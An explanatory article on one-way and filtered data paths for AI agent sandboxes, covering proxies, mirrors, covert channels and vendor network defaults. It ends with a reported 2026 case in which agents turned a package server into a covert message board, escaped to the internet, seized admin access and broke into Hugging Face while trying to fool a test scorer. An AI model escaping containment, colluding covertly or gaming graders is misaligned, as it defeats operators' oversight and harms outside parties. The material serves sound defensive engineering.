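# One-way and filtered data paths for AI agent sandboxes that need packages, datasets and tools

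## What a contained agent needs, and why a download runs both ways

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools. It runs commands, edits files, looks things up, and uses the output to choose its next step. Developers often run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code can read, change and reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model has chosen, such as editing a slide deck. The model itself normally runs outside the sandbox.

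A sandbox also cuts the agent off from things it needs. Most tasks have dependencies, which are packages, datasets, model files or tools that the task requires but does not contain, and most of those are on the public internet. Engineers can bring them in several ways. An allowlist names the only destinations or items that the sandbox may use. A caching proxy is a server that fetches packages on request and keeps copies, while an offline mirror is a copy that someone fills in advance and that cannot fetch anything. Government networks also use data diodes, whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, and guards, which inspect and often rebuild each item before letting it pass. All of these stand between a source side, which has the internet connection, and a sandbox side, where the agent's code runs. They differ mainly in how they handle the fact that the side receiving a file must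 also send data.

### Why developers confine agents, and what they must then supply

One reason for confinement is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, document or tool output and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, notes that the same injection may do little harm in a tightly sandboxed agent but lead to data theft in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. The other reason is that, even without an attacker, an agent can pursue a harmless request by means its user never intended. In July 2026, during security tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

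An agent's needs depend on its job. A coding agent needs the libraries that its project imports, a compiler for those that arrive as source code, and documentation. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, an account of a production system by the engineer simedw, adds copies of public code repositories and the ability to search. An agent doing machine-learning research needs datasets and model files. A security-testing agent needs the program it will attack and the tools for taking that program apart.

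Some packages, datasets and tools can be loaded into the sandbox before the task starts, which may be enough for a narrow, repetitive task. But an agent often learns what it lacks partway through, from an error message that names a missing library. For some tasks, OpenAI disabled internet access but let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, a package server it hosted internally, so that models could install software. That server was connected to the internet to download packages, so the sandboxes still had an indirect connection to the outside.

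### One installation, message by message

Suppose an agent in a sandbox with ordinary internet access installs beautifulsoup4, a Python library for reading web pages. The agent runs pip, Python's standard installer, which downloads the library from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

1. pip needs the numeric address of pypi.org, so the sandbox sends a lookup to the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. The lookup contains text chosen on the sandbox side, and other servers may relay it a long way. simedw found that a standard setting for isolating containers blocked direct outbound traffic but left a name-lookup service attached, through which data could still get out. The production system therefore has no name lookup inside the sandbox at all.

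2. The sandbox opens an encrypted connection. Packets travel both ways before any content moves, because the two ends have to acknowledge each other and agree on keys. The registry receives a network address for the sandbox or its gateway, which Python Software Foundation's *Privacy Notice* lists among the data it may collect.

3. pip requests the index page for the package. Under the specification in Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API*, the package's name forms part of the address that pip requests, so the name has to leave the sandbox. A description of the machine goes with it. The developer cosmicexplorer, in *pre-PEP*, a proposal to standardise that description, listed the versions of several system libraries and of the Rust compiler, plus a guess at whether the installation is part of an automated build, and complained that users are largely unaware of it.

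4. PyPI returns the index, a list of the package's files. In the example that PyPI's *Index API* gives for beautifulsoup4, each entry carries a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that the downloaded file must match. The files themselves are on a second host, so the sandbox sends another lookup and opens another connection.

5. pip picks a version and requests the file, or first a small metadata file if the registry offers one. Either request identifies the exact release. For each download, according to Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a logging program writes the time, project, version, installer and Python version into a public dataset.

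6. The metadata names further packages, and pip requests an index page for each of those as well. It has no complete list at the start. pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* explains that the installer fetches dependency information on demand, one candidate at a time, and pip's *Dependency Resolution* adds that when an early guess about versions turns out wrong, pip discards some work and tries another path. It may download several versions of one package along the way.

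7. pip installs what it has fetched. A wheel, Python's ready-built format, mostly needs unpacking. A source distribution needs building, and the build runs code that came with the package. A July 2026 notice on Python's security-announce mailing list (2026) called installing source distributions from an untrusted index "already an unsafe operation" for this reason. Code that runs at this point can send whatever the sandbox's network allows.

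Nearly all of this traffic, measured in bytes, is inbound. When a non-malicious installer connects to a well-run registry, the small outbound part consists of a few names and version numbers. But the software in the sandbox composes these requests, so their content is only as trustworthy as that software. Pip also can't work without them, because each request depends on the reply before it. If an engineer cuts the outbound half of the connection, the installation stops at the name lookup. For the inbound half to work alone, someone on the source side has to make all the requests beforehand, including the ones that only come up at step 6.

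The hash in step 4 detects a file that someone damaged or swapped after the registry listed it, but it doesn't protect against a malicious package that the registry lists with a correct hash.

Install scripts have recently become less of a problem in npm, the standard installer for JavaScript, which used to run scripts from every dependency automatically. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the next version would block these scripts, and the automatic compiling of native code, unless the project had approved them. By default, that version also refuses dependencies that point to a Git repository or an arbitrary web address, so a package can't make the installer download from a server its author chose unless the default is changed. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed the change in July. But the agent installs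 a package to use it, and the package's code still runs when a program loads it.

### Four flows and three aims

A package installation involves two flows across the sandbox's boundary, and a working agent has two more.

- Content in: packages, datasets, model files, documentation.
- Requests out: lookups, index queries, download requests, and everything that travels with them.
- Results out: the patch, analysis or trained model for which somebody ran the agent.
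- The connection to the model, which carries what the agent has read to the model and the model's next instruction back.

The last need, a connection to the model, is the easiest to forget because it has nothing to do with packages. simedw puts it first among the reasons an agent needs a network, and notes that even a locally run model probably sits outside the sandbox. The connection necessarily carries data both ways and has to stay open for the whole task. It is also hard to restrict with simple tools, because a firewall rule that allows traffic to a model provider's address allows every operation the provider offers, under any customer's credentials. Replacing the package path with one-way hardware does not change this connection.

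Operators also have more than one thing in mind when they say that a sandbox should be secure. They may want to keep secrets in, so that private code or credentials do not reach outsiders. They may want to keep harmful content out, so that a malicious package or a hidden instruction does not reach the agent. Or they may want to keep the agent from acting on outsiders, for instance by attacking somebody else's server. These aims come apart in practice:

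- A data diode that feeds a copy of a registry into the sandbox keeps secrets in as far as that path is concerned, since no request can travel back. It delivers a malicious package as faithfully as a good one.
- A proxy that serves only packages a reviewer has checked does well at keeping harmful content out. The agent still writes the requests, and, as simedw concedes of the proxy design, data can leave through any destination that the operator allows.
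- A hacking exercise against a made-up company holds no real secrets to lose. OpenAI reported that in one such exercise, which the testing firm Irregular had misconfigured, a model reached the internet and exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name.

Frontier Model Forum passes on a popular rule of thumb that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, because an attacker who can plant instructions needs all three to steal the data. This is sound advice about theft, but it covers only part of the problem. The model in the Irregular exercise needed only the ability to communicate and an instruction to break into something.

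### Confinement and covert channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program written by someone else, and wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson defined the confinement problem as constraining a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. An agent's operator is in the customer's position, although the data could also go to someone other than the program's owner, such as whoever planted an instruction, or to another agent.

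Lampson collected examples of leaks and sorted them into three kinds. Storage is anything the confined program can write and an unconfined one can read. Legitimate channels are meant to carry information out, such as the bill, which the service's owner has to receive and in which the service could encode extra information. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is. Later writers extended the term to storage, and a covert channel now usually means any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

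A package request resembles Lampson's bill because the registry has to receive it and it can carry more information than its purpose requires. A package server on which agents can leave files is storage in Lampson's sense. OpenAI's agents used one such server, Artifactory, as a message board in 2026.

Lampson's remedies also apply here. Total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program, would work, but Lampson rejected it as impractical. A weaker rule requires any program that the confined one calls to be either trusted or confined itself. A package server with its own internet connection is not confined, so the whole arrangement depends on trusting it. Another remedy is masking, in which the caller, rather than the confined program, determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. An offline mirror applies that idea to packages, since the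 operator decides what to request before the agent starts.

Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where closing a covert channel is impractical, he suggested limiting how much it can carry. Restricting the form of the bill, for example, cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes far more work.

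### Secrecy rules, integrity rules and the agent between them

Military computing produced two formal rules about which way information may flow. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began the work behind the secrecy rule. Under this rule, every program and file has a secrecy level, and a program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. Information can then move only upwards, even through an untrusted program.

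The integrity rule comes from *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977). Its strict form reverses the secrecy rule and uses levels to measure trustworthiness. A program may read only what is at least as trustworthy as itself, and may modify only what is no more trustworthy than itself. One of the threats Biba had in mind was a subsystem that foists a malicious subroutine on another, which is roughly what happens when an agent installs a bad package.

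Biba also restated the secrecy rule to cover calls between programs. A request for service counts as a kind of writing because it changes the state of the program that receives it. If L stands for secrecy level, program *s* may call program *t* only when L(*s*) ≤ L(*t*). A download in which the sandbox requests a package and waits for the registry's answer needs a call in each direction. It therefore requires both L(sandbox) ≤ L(registry) and L(registry) ≤ L(sandbox), so the two levels must be equal. A sandbox that holds anything more secret than a public registry may therefore read public packages but may not request them.

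An agent sandbox fits badly into either scheme. Its secrecy level is high because it may hold a company's private code, and its integrity level is low because the agent can be manipulated and runs code written by strangers. These labels allow public packages in but block requests and results from going anywhere less secret. They also block the agent's patch from entering the company's main code base, which has a higher integrity level. Raising the sandbox's integrity level would let the patch through, but the sandbox could then no longer read packages from the internet. Data flows both ways between the sandbox and the model, so the model's servers must have the same secrecy level as the sandbox. This means the operator trusts the provider with everything the agent reads.

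So a useful sandbox will normally make an exception to one rule or the other by giving a person or device the authority to release a result or vouch for a package. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that covert channels are beyond the scope of such controls, so even following the rules exactly would not be enough.

Operators can avoid part of the problem by putting fewer secrets in the sandbox. simedw does this with credentials by giving the agent a meaningless placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key after the request leaves the sandbox. Private source code is harder to leave out when the agent's task is to change it.

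## Allowlists, caching proxies and offline mirrors

Before a package can enter a sandbox, a person or program has to request it from a registry. Common arrangements differ in who or what creates that request and whether it is sent before the agent starts or while it is working. To compare them, an engineer needs to know which component has contact with both the source and the sandbox, who can write to that component, and what happens when the agent needs an item the component doesn't have.

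### From a filtered connection to a finished image

Direct access to allowlisted registries is the simplest arrangement. The sandbox connects to PyPI or npm itself, and a filter at the boundary refuses any destination that is not on the list. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, works this way at its "Common dependencies" access level, according to Kiro's *Internet Access*. The filter connects to both sides but only relays traffic, so the sandbox still exchanges data directly with the registry. The operator controls which registries are on the list, but anyone with an account can publish packages to them. If a requested package doesn't exist, the registry returns an error. Some sandboxes let a person decide whether to allow an unlisted host instead of refusing it automatically. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an optional sandbox for the user's own computer that normally prompts the user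 about each new host. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, prompts its operator in real time, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*.

These filters usually read only the host name, because encryption hides the rest. An inspecting proxy ends the encrypted connection at the boundary, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the registry. The operator has to make the sandbox trust the proxy's certificates, and can then write rules about individual requests. Under the policy in NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, for example, the version-control program git may copy code from GitHub but may not push code to it, a rule that a host name filter could not enforce. According to *Sandbox firewall*, the cloud hosting company Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains where the operator has written a rule that needs it. For programs that refuse a substitute certificate, an early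 version of Docker's agent sandboxes, described in Docker's *Network policies*, had a bypass mode in which the proxy could not see the content. With inspection, requests still go to the same registry, so a missing package produces the same error. The proxy connects to both the sandbox and the outside network, sees more than a filter does, and often holds credentials, so only the operator should be able to change it.

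With a caching proxy, the sandbox no longer connects to the registry. The proxy does, but only to download packages missing from its store. devpi works this way for Python, and Artifactory does for many kinds of package. These downloads happen with no person involved, which is convenient but requires the proxy to stay connected to both the sandbox and the internet. The sandbox can write to the proxy indirectly, since requesting a new package adds a file to the store. It can also write directly if its account can upload, which is how OpenAI's agents left messages on Artifactory. If the proxy can't supply a package, the installer may bypass it. Microsoft's *Registry Proxy and Air-Gapped Installs* documents a setting that makes APM, a package manager for agents, stop with an error instead of silently downloading from GitHub.

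An offline mirror stores files before anyone requests them. A full mirror usually does this by regularly downloading every package and version it doesn't yet have, according to PyPI Stats, a site that reports Python download figures. To take the mirror offline, somebody moves the store to the sandbox side and serves it from a machine with no route to the internet. For isolated networks, velodex's *From bandersnatch*, the manual of a Python package server, recommends running the download on a connected network and then carrying the data directory across. Only that transfer connects the two sides, and the download job alone determines its contents. A package that isn't in the store remains unavailable until the next transfer.

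Product names can mislead. Posit's *PyPI Mirror* behaves like a caching proxy because it stores packages locally as users download them, although it offers "a full mirror of all packages available on PyPI".

A curated mirror contains only items that somebody has chosen, and only the people who approve additions can write to it. Missing items are much more common than with a full mirror, so the agent needs a way to request them. A curated mirror also does little if the sandbox can still reach the public registry. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, its data-analysis application, Claude Science, automatically removes PyPI's hosts from the sandbox's allowlist when an administrator sets up a Python mirror. It leaves npm, the R registries and GitHub on the allowlist, so the curation covers only Python, and a user can undo it by adding PyPI back.

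Engineers can also avoid a package server by installing everything in advance in an image, the file-system copy from which every sandbox starts. The machine that builds the image needs the internet, but no package component connects to both the internet and the sandbox while the agent runs. The agent can change its own copy of the image but not the original. If a library is missing, the agent has to work without it, write the code itself or give up. For example, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists tools for eight programming environments, from Python to C++, along with Docker and two databases, in the image for Claude Code's cloud sessions. But the image lacks Microsoft's .NET tools, which a user has to install through a script.

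In a two-phase setup, the sandbox has internet access while scripts install the dependencies and loses it before the agent starts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works this way in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent phase is offline by default, and OpenAI removes the environment's secrets before it begins. Because the same sandbox connects to the internet and later runs the agent, anything that runs during setup, including build code from the packages, can write files that the agent later uses. It can also send data out while the connection is open. If the agent needs a library that setup didn't install, it can't install it offline, and a person has to change the setup or switch the network back on.

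The agent must not be able to control the switch between phases. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes a firewall that runs on the host machine, where sandboxed code can't alter it, and whose rules the operator can replace without a restart. In a worked example, Vercel copies data in, cuts off everything but the model while the agent works, opens one storage location for the results, and then closes all access. Claude Code's cloud sessions also begin with a setup script, and Anthropic reuses a snapshot of the result for about seven days. The script uses the same network setting as the session, so setting network access to "None" makes its installations fail and can't provide an online setup followed by an offline agent.

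### What agent products allow by default

Docker changed its sandboxes' network defaults during 2026. In March, a new sandbox could reach the whole public internet but not private networks. By May, Docker's *Policies* described a menu that requires the user to pick one of three policies on first start. Other makers' defaults are quite different.

| Product | Settings | Starting point | Public registries at the start |
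|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Open, Balanced, Locked Down | User must choose | Yes, under Open and Balanced |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Written policy for each program | Deny anything unlisted | PyPI, for Python tools |
| Vercel Sandbox | Allow all, deny all, own rules | Allow all | Yes |
| Amazon's Kiro | GitHub only, common dependencies, open internet, own list | User chooses a level | Yes, from the second level up |
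| OpenAI Codex, cloud | Off, or on with a choice of allowlists | Online setup, offline agent | During setup only |
| OpenAI Codex, local | Off, on, on with domain rules | Off | No |
| Anthropic Claude Code, cloud | None, Trusted, Full, Custom | Trusted | Yes |
| Anthropic Claude Code, local | Allowlist with prompts | Sandbox off; empty list once on | After the user approves each host |

An operator who picks a ready-made allowlist to install Python packages also allows access to many hosts that are not package registries. The "Common dependencies" list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has 71 domains, including google.com, microsoft.com, azure.com and github.com. A December 2025 version of Kiro's *Internet Access* has the same 71 and adds two of Amazon's own. Both lists still contain rubyforge.org, a code host that closed in 2014. Anthropic's Trusted list names more individual hosts, but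 it also includes whole sections of Amazon's and Google's clouds, as well as monitoring services built to receive data.

NVIDIA's policy is narrower because it considers which program is making the connection. The proxy permits a connection only if the destination and the calling program appear in the same block of rules. In NVIDIA's example, pip can reach PyPI but not GitHub's API, and the agent program can reach that API but not PyPI. This is useful against a stray tool that tries to send data to a registry, but less useful against the agent, which can run pip itself. The default block for PyPI also lists the Python interpreter, so any Python program run by that interpreter can reach PyPI. For tighter control, NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent* suggests replacing PyPI's address with that of an internal index. The default policy contains no npm registry, so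 a JavaScript project needs an extra rule.

"No network" also has several meanings. Docker's Locked Down setting blocks even the connection to the model, so an agent inside the sandbox can't work until the user allows its provider. With Claude Code's None setting, the connection to Anthropic stays open, GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy, and connectors to outside services still work because their traffic passes through Anthropic's servers. The local sandboxes have other gaps. Claude Code's covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in web tools follow different rules, and if the sandbox can't start, the program by default runs commands without it. In local Codex, turning on the network without also enabling the domain rules allows unrestricted access.

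The effect of an empty allowlist varies by product, so it isn't safe to guess. Vercel treats a policy with no allowed destinations as a ban on all outbound traffic. But when an organisation combines several Docker policies and the resulting allowlist is empty, the sandbox can reach anything that no rule explicitly denies, according to the August 2026 version of Docker's *Network policies*. Tuttle lists empty allowlists that fail open among the recurring ways sandboxes lose containment.

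### How to build an offline mirror

Copying a whole registry saves the engineer from choosing packages. PyPI reported a total size of 43.6 TB in August 2026, which would take four days to download over a fully used gigabit connection. *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), from piwheels, a project that builds Python packages for small computers, lists 736,344 packages and 8,234,245 versions in March, nearly three times as many versions as in 2021. Much of the registry is useless to any particular sandbox. For example, six projects that hold nightly test builds of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, account for 1.76 TB, or 4% of the total.

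npm has more packages. Sandworm, which makes tools for auditing JavaScript dependencies, counted 3,342,873 of them in 2023, over four times PyPI's figure for 2026. npm's *Crawler policy* lets anyone copy all the metadata, and download package files "for inspection or experimentation", which may or may not cover a mirror in daily use. The policy also estimates that a crawler making one request per second would need three days to index every package. That was true of a registry with about 260,000 packages, and at the 2023 count it would take 39 days. In February 2025 GitHub, which owns npm, announced that it would retire the streaming interface on which mirroring tools had relied.

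A full mirror also starts to go out of date immediately. PyPI (2025) reported more than 3.9 million new files that year, so a mirror that updates weekly is about 75,000 files behind by the end of each week. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*, from an open-source security foundation, reports nearly 900 new packages a day in 2026, about two and a half times the 2025 average. An offline mirror also keeps serving a package that the registry has withdrawn until the next delivery deletes it.

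A curated mirror holds much less data than a full one, but somebody has to work out what belongs in it. For Python, the usual tool is Bandersnatch, which can copy everything or filter by package name, by a project's list of requirements, by platform, or by keeping only recent releases. Bandersnatch's *Mirror Configuration* describes a few basic settings, including the source registry, storage directory, request timeout and number of parallel downloads, and recommends keeping that last number low to avoid overwhelming the source. Producing the list of packages is harder and takes several steps.

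1. Choose the starting packages. A project's own dependency file is the obvious source, but it covers only what the project already uses. To find out what else agents tend to want, an engineer can run typical tasks through a caching proxy and see what it collects.

2. Resolve the dependencies. The engineer runs a resolver on the source side until every requirement, direct or indirect, has a match. beautifulsoup4 requires two further packages, soupsieve and typing-extensions. It can also use lxml, a faster parser, but a resolver leaves optional packages out unless someone asks for them. An agent that decides halfway through a task that it wants lxml will not find it.

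3. Write a lockfile. This is a file in which the resolver records the exact version of every package it selected, including the indirect ones. npm has long had its own format, and Python adopted a common one in 2025. With a lockfile the installer no longer searches among versions, so it requests the same set of files each time. A mirror that holds only those files supports only that solution, and an agent that needs an older version of one library will fail. Storing several versions of each package gives the agent more room at the price of a bigger mirror.

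4. Add hash pins. For each file, the lockfile records a cryptographic hash, usually computed with SHA-256 for Python and SHA-512 for npm. The installer stops if a file doesn't match. In pip's strict mode, one hash is enough to make hashes compulsory for every package in the installation. Microsoft's APM checks the recorded hash wherever the file came from, so a proxy that altered a package would cause an error rather than an infection. This protects the copy on its way from the moment of pinning to the moment of installation, so long as the pins themselves are safe. If the agent can edit the lockfile, the operator needs a second copy that it can't edit.

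5. Fetch the right builds. Python packages that contain compiled code come in separate files for each combination of operating system, processor and often Python version. Requirements vary too: click, a library for command-line programs, needs the colorama package only on Windows. An engineer who resolves dependencies on a Mac for a Linux sandbox can end up with the wrong files and an incomplete list. If no ready-made build exists, the sandbox has to compile the source, for which it needs a compiler and build tools that the project's lockfile often omits.

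This procedure misses files that some software downloads when it runs rather than when it installs. NLTK, a Python library for language processing, fetches its word lists on request. Playwright, which automates web browsers, downloads the browsers separately. Anthropic's Trusted list includes a host that serves only programs for Prisma, a database toolkit whose package is on npm. Engineers usually find these cases by running the software offline and seeing what breaks.

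Operating system packages need the same treatment. Debian keeps dated snapshots of its whole archive, so a builder can choose a date and get the packages as they were that day. Posit sells dated snapshots of PyPI. A single date is easier to manage than thousands of version numbers, but a snapshot lacks any security fixes released after its date.

A container image bundles a program with its file system. Its publisher can later move its readable label to a different image, so a builder who wants a fixed copy records the image's digest, a hash of its contents, instead of the label. Zarf, an open-source tool for delivering software to disconnected systems, automates the transfer for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. On a connected computer, Zarf collects the images, configuration files and code repositories that an application needs into a single archive. On the isolated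 side, it loads them into a registry inside the cluster and rewrites the application's references to point there.

Datasets have no standard installer or dependency resolver. Hugging Face stores each dataset with its history, so a builder can record the exact revision. For files from an ordinary website, the builder has to compute and keep the hashes. Size can become the main obstacle. Hugging Face listed FineWeb, a collection of web text for training language models, at 44 TB when it was released in 2024, about as much as the whole of PyPI.

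### Which of these paths are one-way?

"One-way" can describe the movement of files or, more strictly, of information. Under the stricter definition, a path into the sandbox is one-way if nothing the sandbox does can change what anyone on the source side observes through that path.

A read-only caching proxy is one-way only in the first sense. If the operator disables uploads, agents can only download packages, so they can't use the proxy's store as a message board. But when an agent requests a package that the proxy doesn't have, the proxy requests it from the registry, and that request carries information the agent chose. Limiting the proxy to a fixed list of packages reduces what those requests can reveal, but doesn't eliminate it. Disconnecting the proxy from the registry does, and makes the proxy an offline mirror. This need not require different software, since velodex can fill its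 store on request or in advance.

A read-only caching proxy is a reasonable barrier between an agent and other people's servers, because the agent can reach only the proxy and the proxy contacts only registries. This protection depends on the proxy's own software, and in July 2026 a flaw in Artifactory let OpenAI's models through. Even without such a flaw, the proxy is weaker at keeping secrets in, because it makes outbound requests as part of its normal operation.

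An allowlist that includes a site where anyone can post gives even less protection. The standard example is github.com, which is on the preset lists of Docker, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Docker warns users that allowing it "permits access to any content on that domain", including what other users post, and the March version of its documentation added that agents could use such domains to send data out. Anthropic gives a similar warning about github.com for Claude Code's local sandbox. These companies include the domain anyway because it hosts so much software, including packages that registries link to but don't host. Anyone can also publish to the PyPI and npm registries. Whether a sandbox can do so depends on what credentials it can obtain and whether the allowlist covers the registry's upload service as well as its download service.

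Vendors restrict sandbox network access in several ways. OpenAI lets operators of Codex in the cloud limit requests to the types meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads. But the sandbox still composes the address in each read request, and that address could carry data out. The restriction also blocks some tools from reading. Git, for example, sends a POST request, a type normally used for submitting data, even when it is only copying a repository. NVIDIA's rules allow that request but block the one that pushes code. Anthropic's GitHub proxy for cloud sessions limits GitHub API access to the session's repositories and accepts pushes only to the session's working branch.

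A blocklist can supplement the allowlist. Claude Science's sandbox always blocks common places for moving data out, such as anonymous file-upload services and certain cloud storage addresses, and neither users nor administrators can remove entries. One of those storage addresses is on the Trusted list for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Anthropic may have good reasons for the difference, but it shows how little agreement there is, even within one company, about which destinations are safe.

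Vercel, Docker and Anthropic all acknowledge a further weakness in filters that check only host names. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a connection approved under one name may end up at another site on the same network. E2B, which also rents out sandboxes for agents, advises customers who need stricter isolation to use dedicated servers or enforce the destination through their own proxy. Vercel recommends narrow, single-purpose host names, but github.com and the general-purpose cloud domains are very broad.

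Blocking web traffic may leave other routes out of a sandbox open. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the security company Check Point showed in 2026 that name lookups could provide an unintended way out of ChatGPT's code sandbox, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in February.

Two-phase setups and prepared images do better on the strict definition because all package requests go out before the agent starts, so the agent can't influence them. For a two-phase setup, this holds only if the software cuts every route before the agent starts. An offline mirror does equally well as long as nobody on the source side learns which packages the agents requested but didn't get.

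Codex's web search is harder to classify. By default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so the content comes from something like an offline mirror of the web. Outside websites receive no requests, which closes off one route for sending data to attackers, and the agent is less exposed to newly planted instructions. The search terms still leave the sandbox, but they go to OpenAI, which already receives what the agent reads because it runs the model.

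## The 2026 failures of sandbox package and network paths

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's research sandboxes used a caching proxy as a message board, then as a route to the internet, and finally as a base for breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a timeline of the events, so the case is unusually good evidence of how such a proxy holds up against capable agents. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also reported that agents had attacked real systems during security tests. Their sandboxes already had an open internet connection, which was a mistake in Anthropic's case and intentional in the institute's.

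### What OpenAI meant the package server to do

In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes the service that ran code for training and testing its models. Each run had its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. Engineers set the network rules separately from the container and varied them by task. OpenAI intended containers to get packages from internal servers, such as JFrog's Artifactory, instead of contacting public registries. Tasks that needed web pages could use another service, WebCache, which retrieved pages under central rules. OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, keep agents away from forbidden destinations, and know which model had done what on the network.

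Artifactory's setup worked against all of these aims. The credential that OpenAI gave agents for downloading packages also let them store files on the server. Many workloads shared that credential, so one agent could read what another had stored, and the login didn't show which of them had stored it. The server also had its own internet connection, and none of these problems was a software flaw.

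Agents could notice each other even without writing anything. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see what others had been installing before any of them tried to communicate. For the investigation, METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days.

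### From a missing file to an outage

The failures began when agents couldn't get files they needed for their tasks. On May 8, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it referred to files on Google Drive that the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, leaving a file on the server as a by-product. On May 12, another agent couldn't get a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. From the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own.

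By May 26, agents had internet access. They exploited a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to outside addresses, and learned part of what they needed from the notes.

On the same day, other agents misused WebCache, the service through which OpenAI did allow them to use the web. They found six Hugging Face credentials exposed online, used them to create a repository, and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's servers. WebCache was for retrieving internet content, but it let the agents make changes on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in. The incident does show that a central web filter can have the same weakness as a package server if it passes on more than read requests.

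On June 26, agents combined the shared credential with another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. They added extensions that let them run their own commands on the server. The volume of their activity brought the server down late on July 4. The next day, OpenAI's responders found an administrator account that no person had created, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Before tests resumed on July 7, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions known to be vulnerable, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. OpenAI notes that the rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

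### Back on the internet in two days

The rebuilt server came online early on July 6, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Just after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached an external website. OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about, but the server was still connected to the internet and agents could still reach it, so the agents only had to find another flaw.

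They also started a new message board that day. According to METR, posting on it required only the permissions needed to install packages. So disabling uploads is not enough to stop agents from leaving messages on a caching proxy. The operator also has to verify that ordinary downloads leave no trace that one agent can influence and others can read, which is hard to do for a large product.

On July 9, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines beneath their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went out through Artifactory, which the sandbox was allowed to reach and which had fewer restrictions.

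The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a given program and retrieve a secret value. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

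On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Artifactory's store also put other sandboxes at risk. Agents got the server to store their own container image under a trusted image's name, so a later request for the trusted image could have returned theirs. OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran it. Checking the image against a digest recorded where the agents couldn't change it should have caught the substitution. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that agents in an earlier test run had left in readable parts of the store, and used them to regain administrator access.

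### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

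After the July outage, responders found clear evidence that agents had taken over the server. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. They treated the outage as a server compromise to repair, and the tests went ahead.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the decisive alert on July 19, over unusual use of identities connected with Artifactory. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed its part on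 July 21.

### More flaws in Artifactory

JFrog published its first fixes for the flaws on July 27. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the release notes for the repaired version listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. JFrog's advisory page now has thirteen entries with that date. Four describe ways to make the server send requests it shouldn't, and five describe ways for a user to gain higher privileges.

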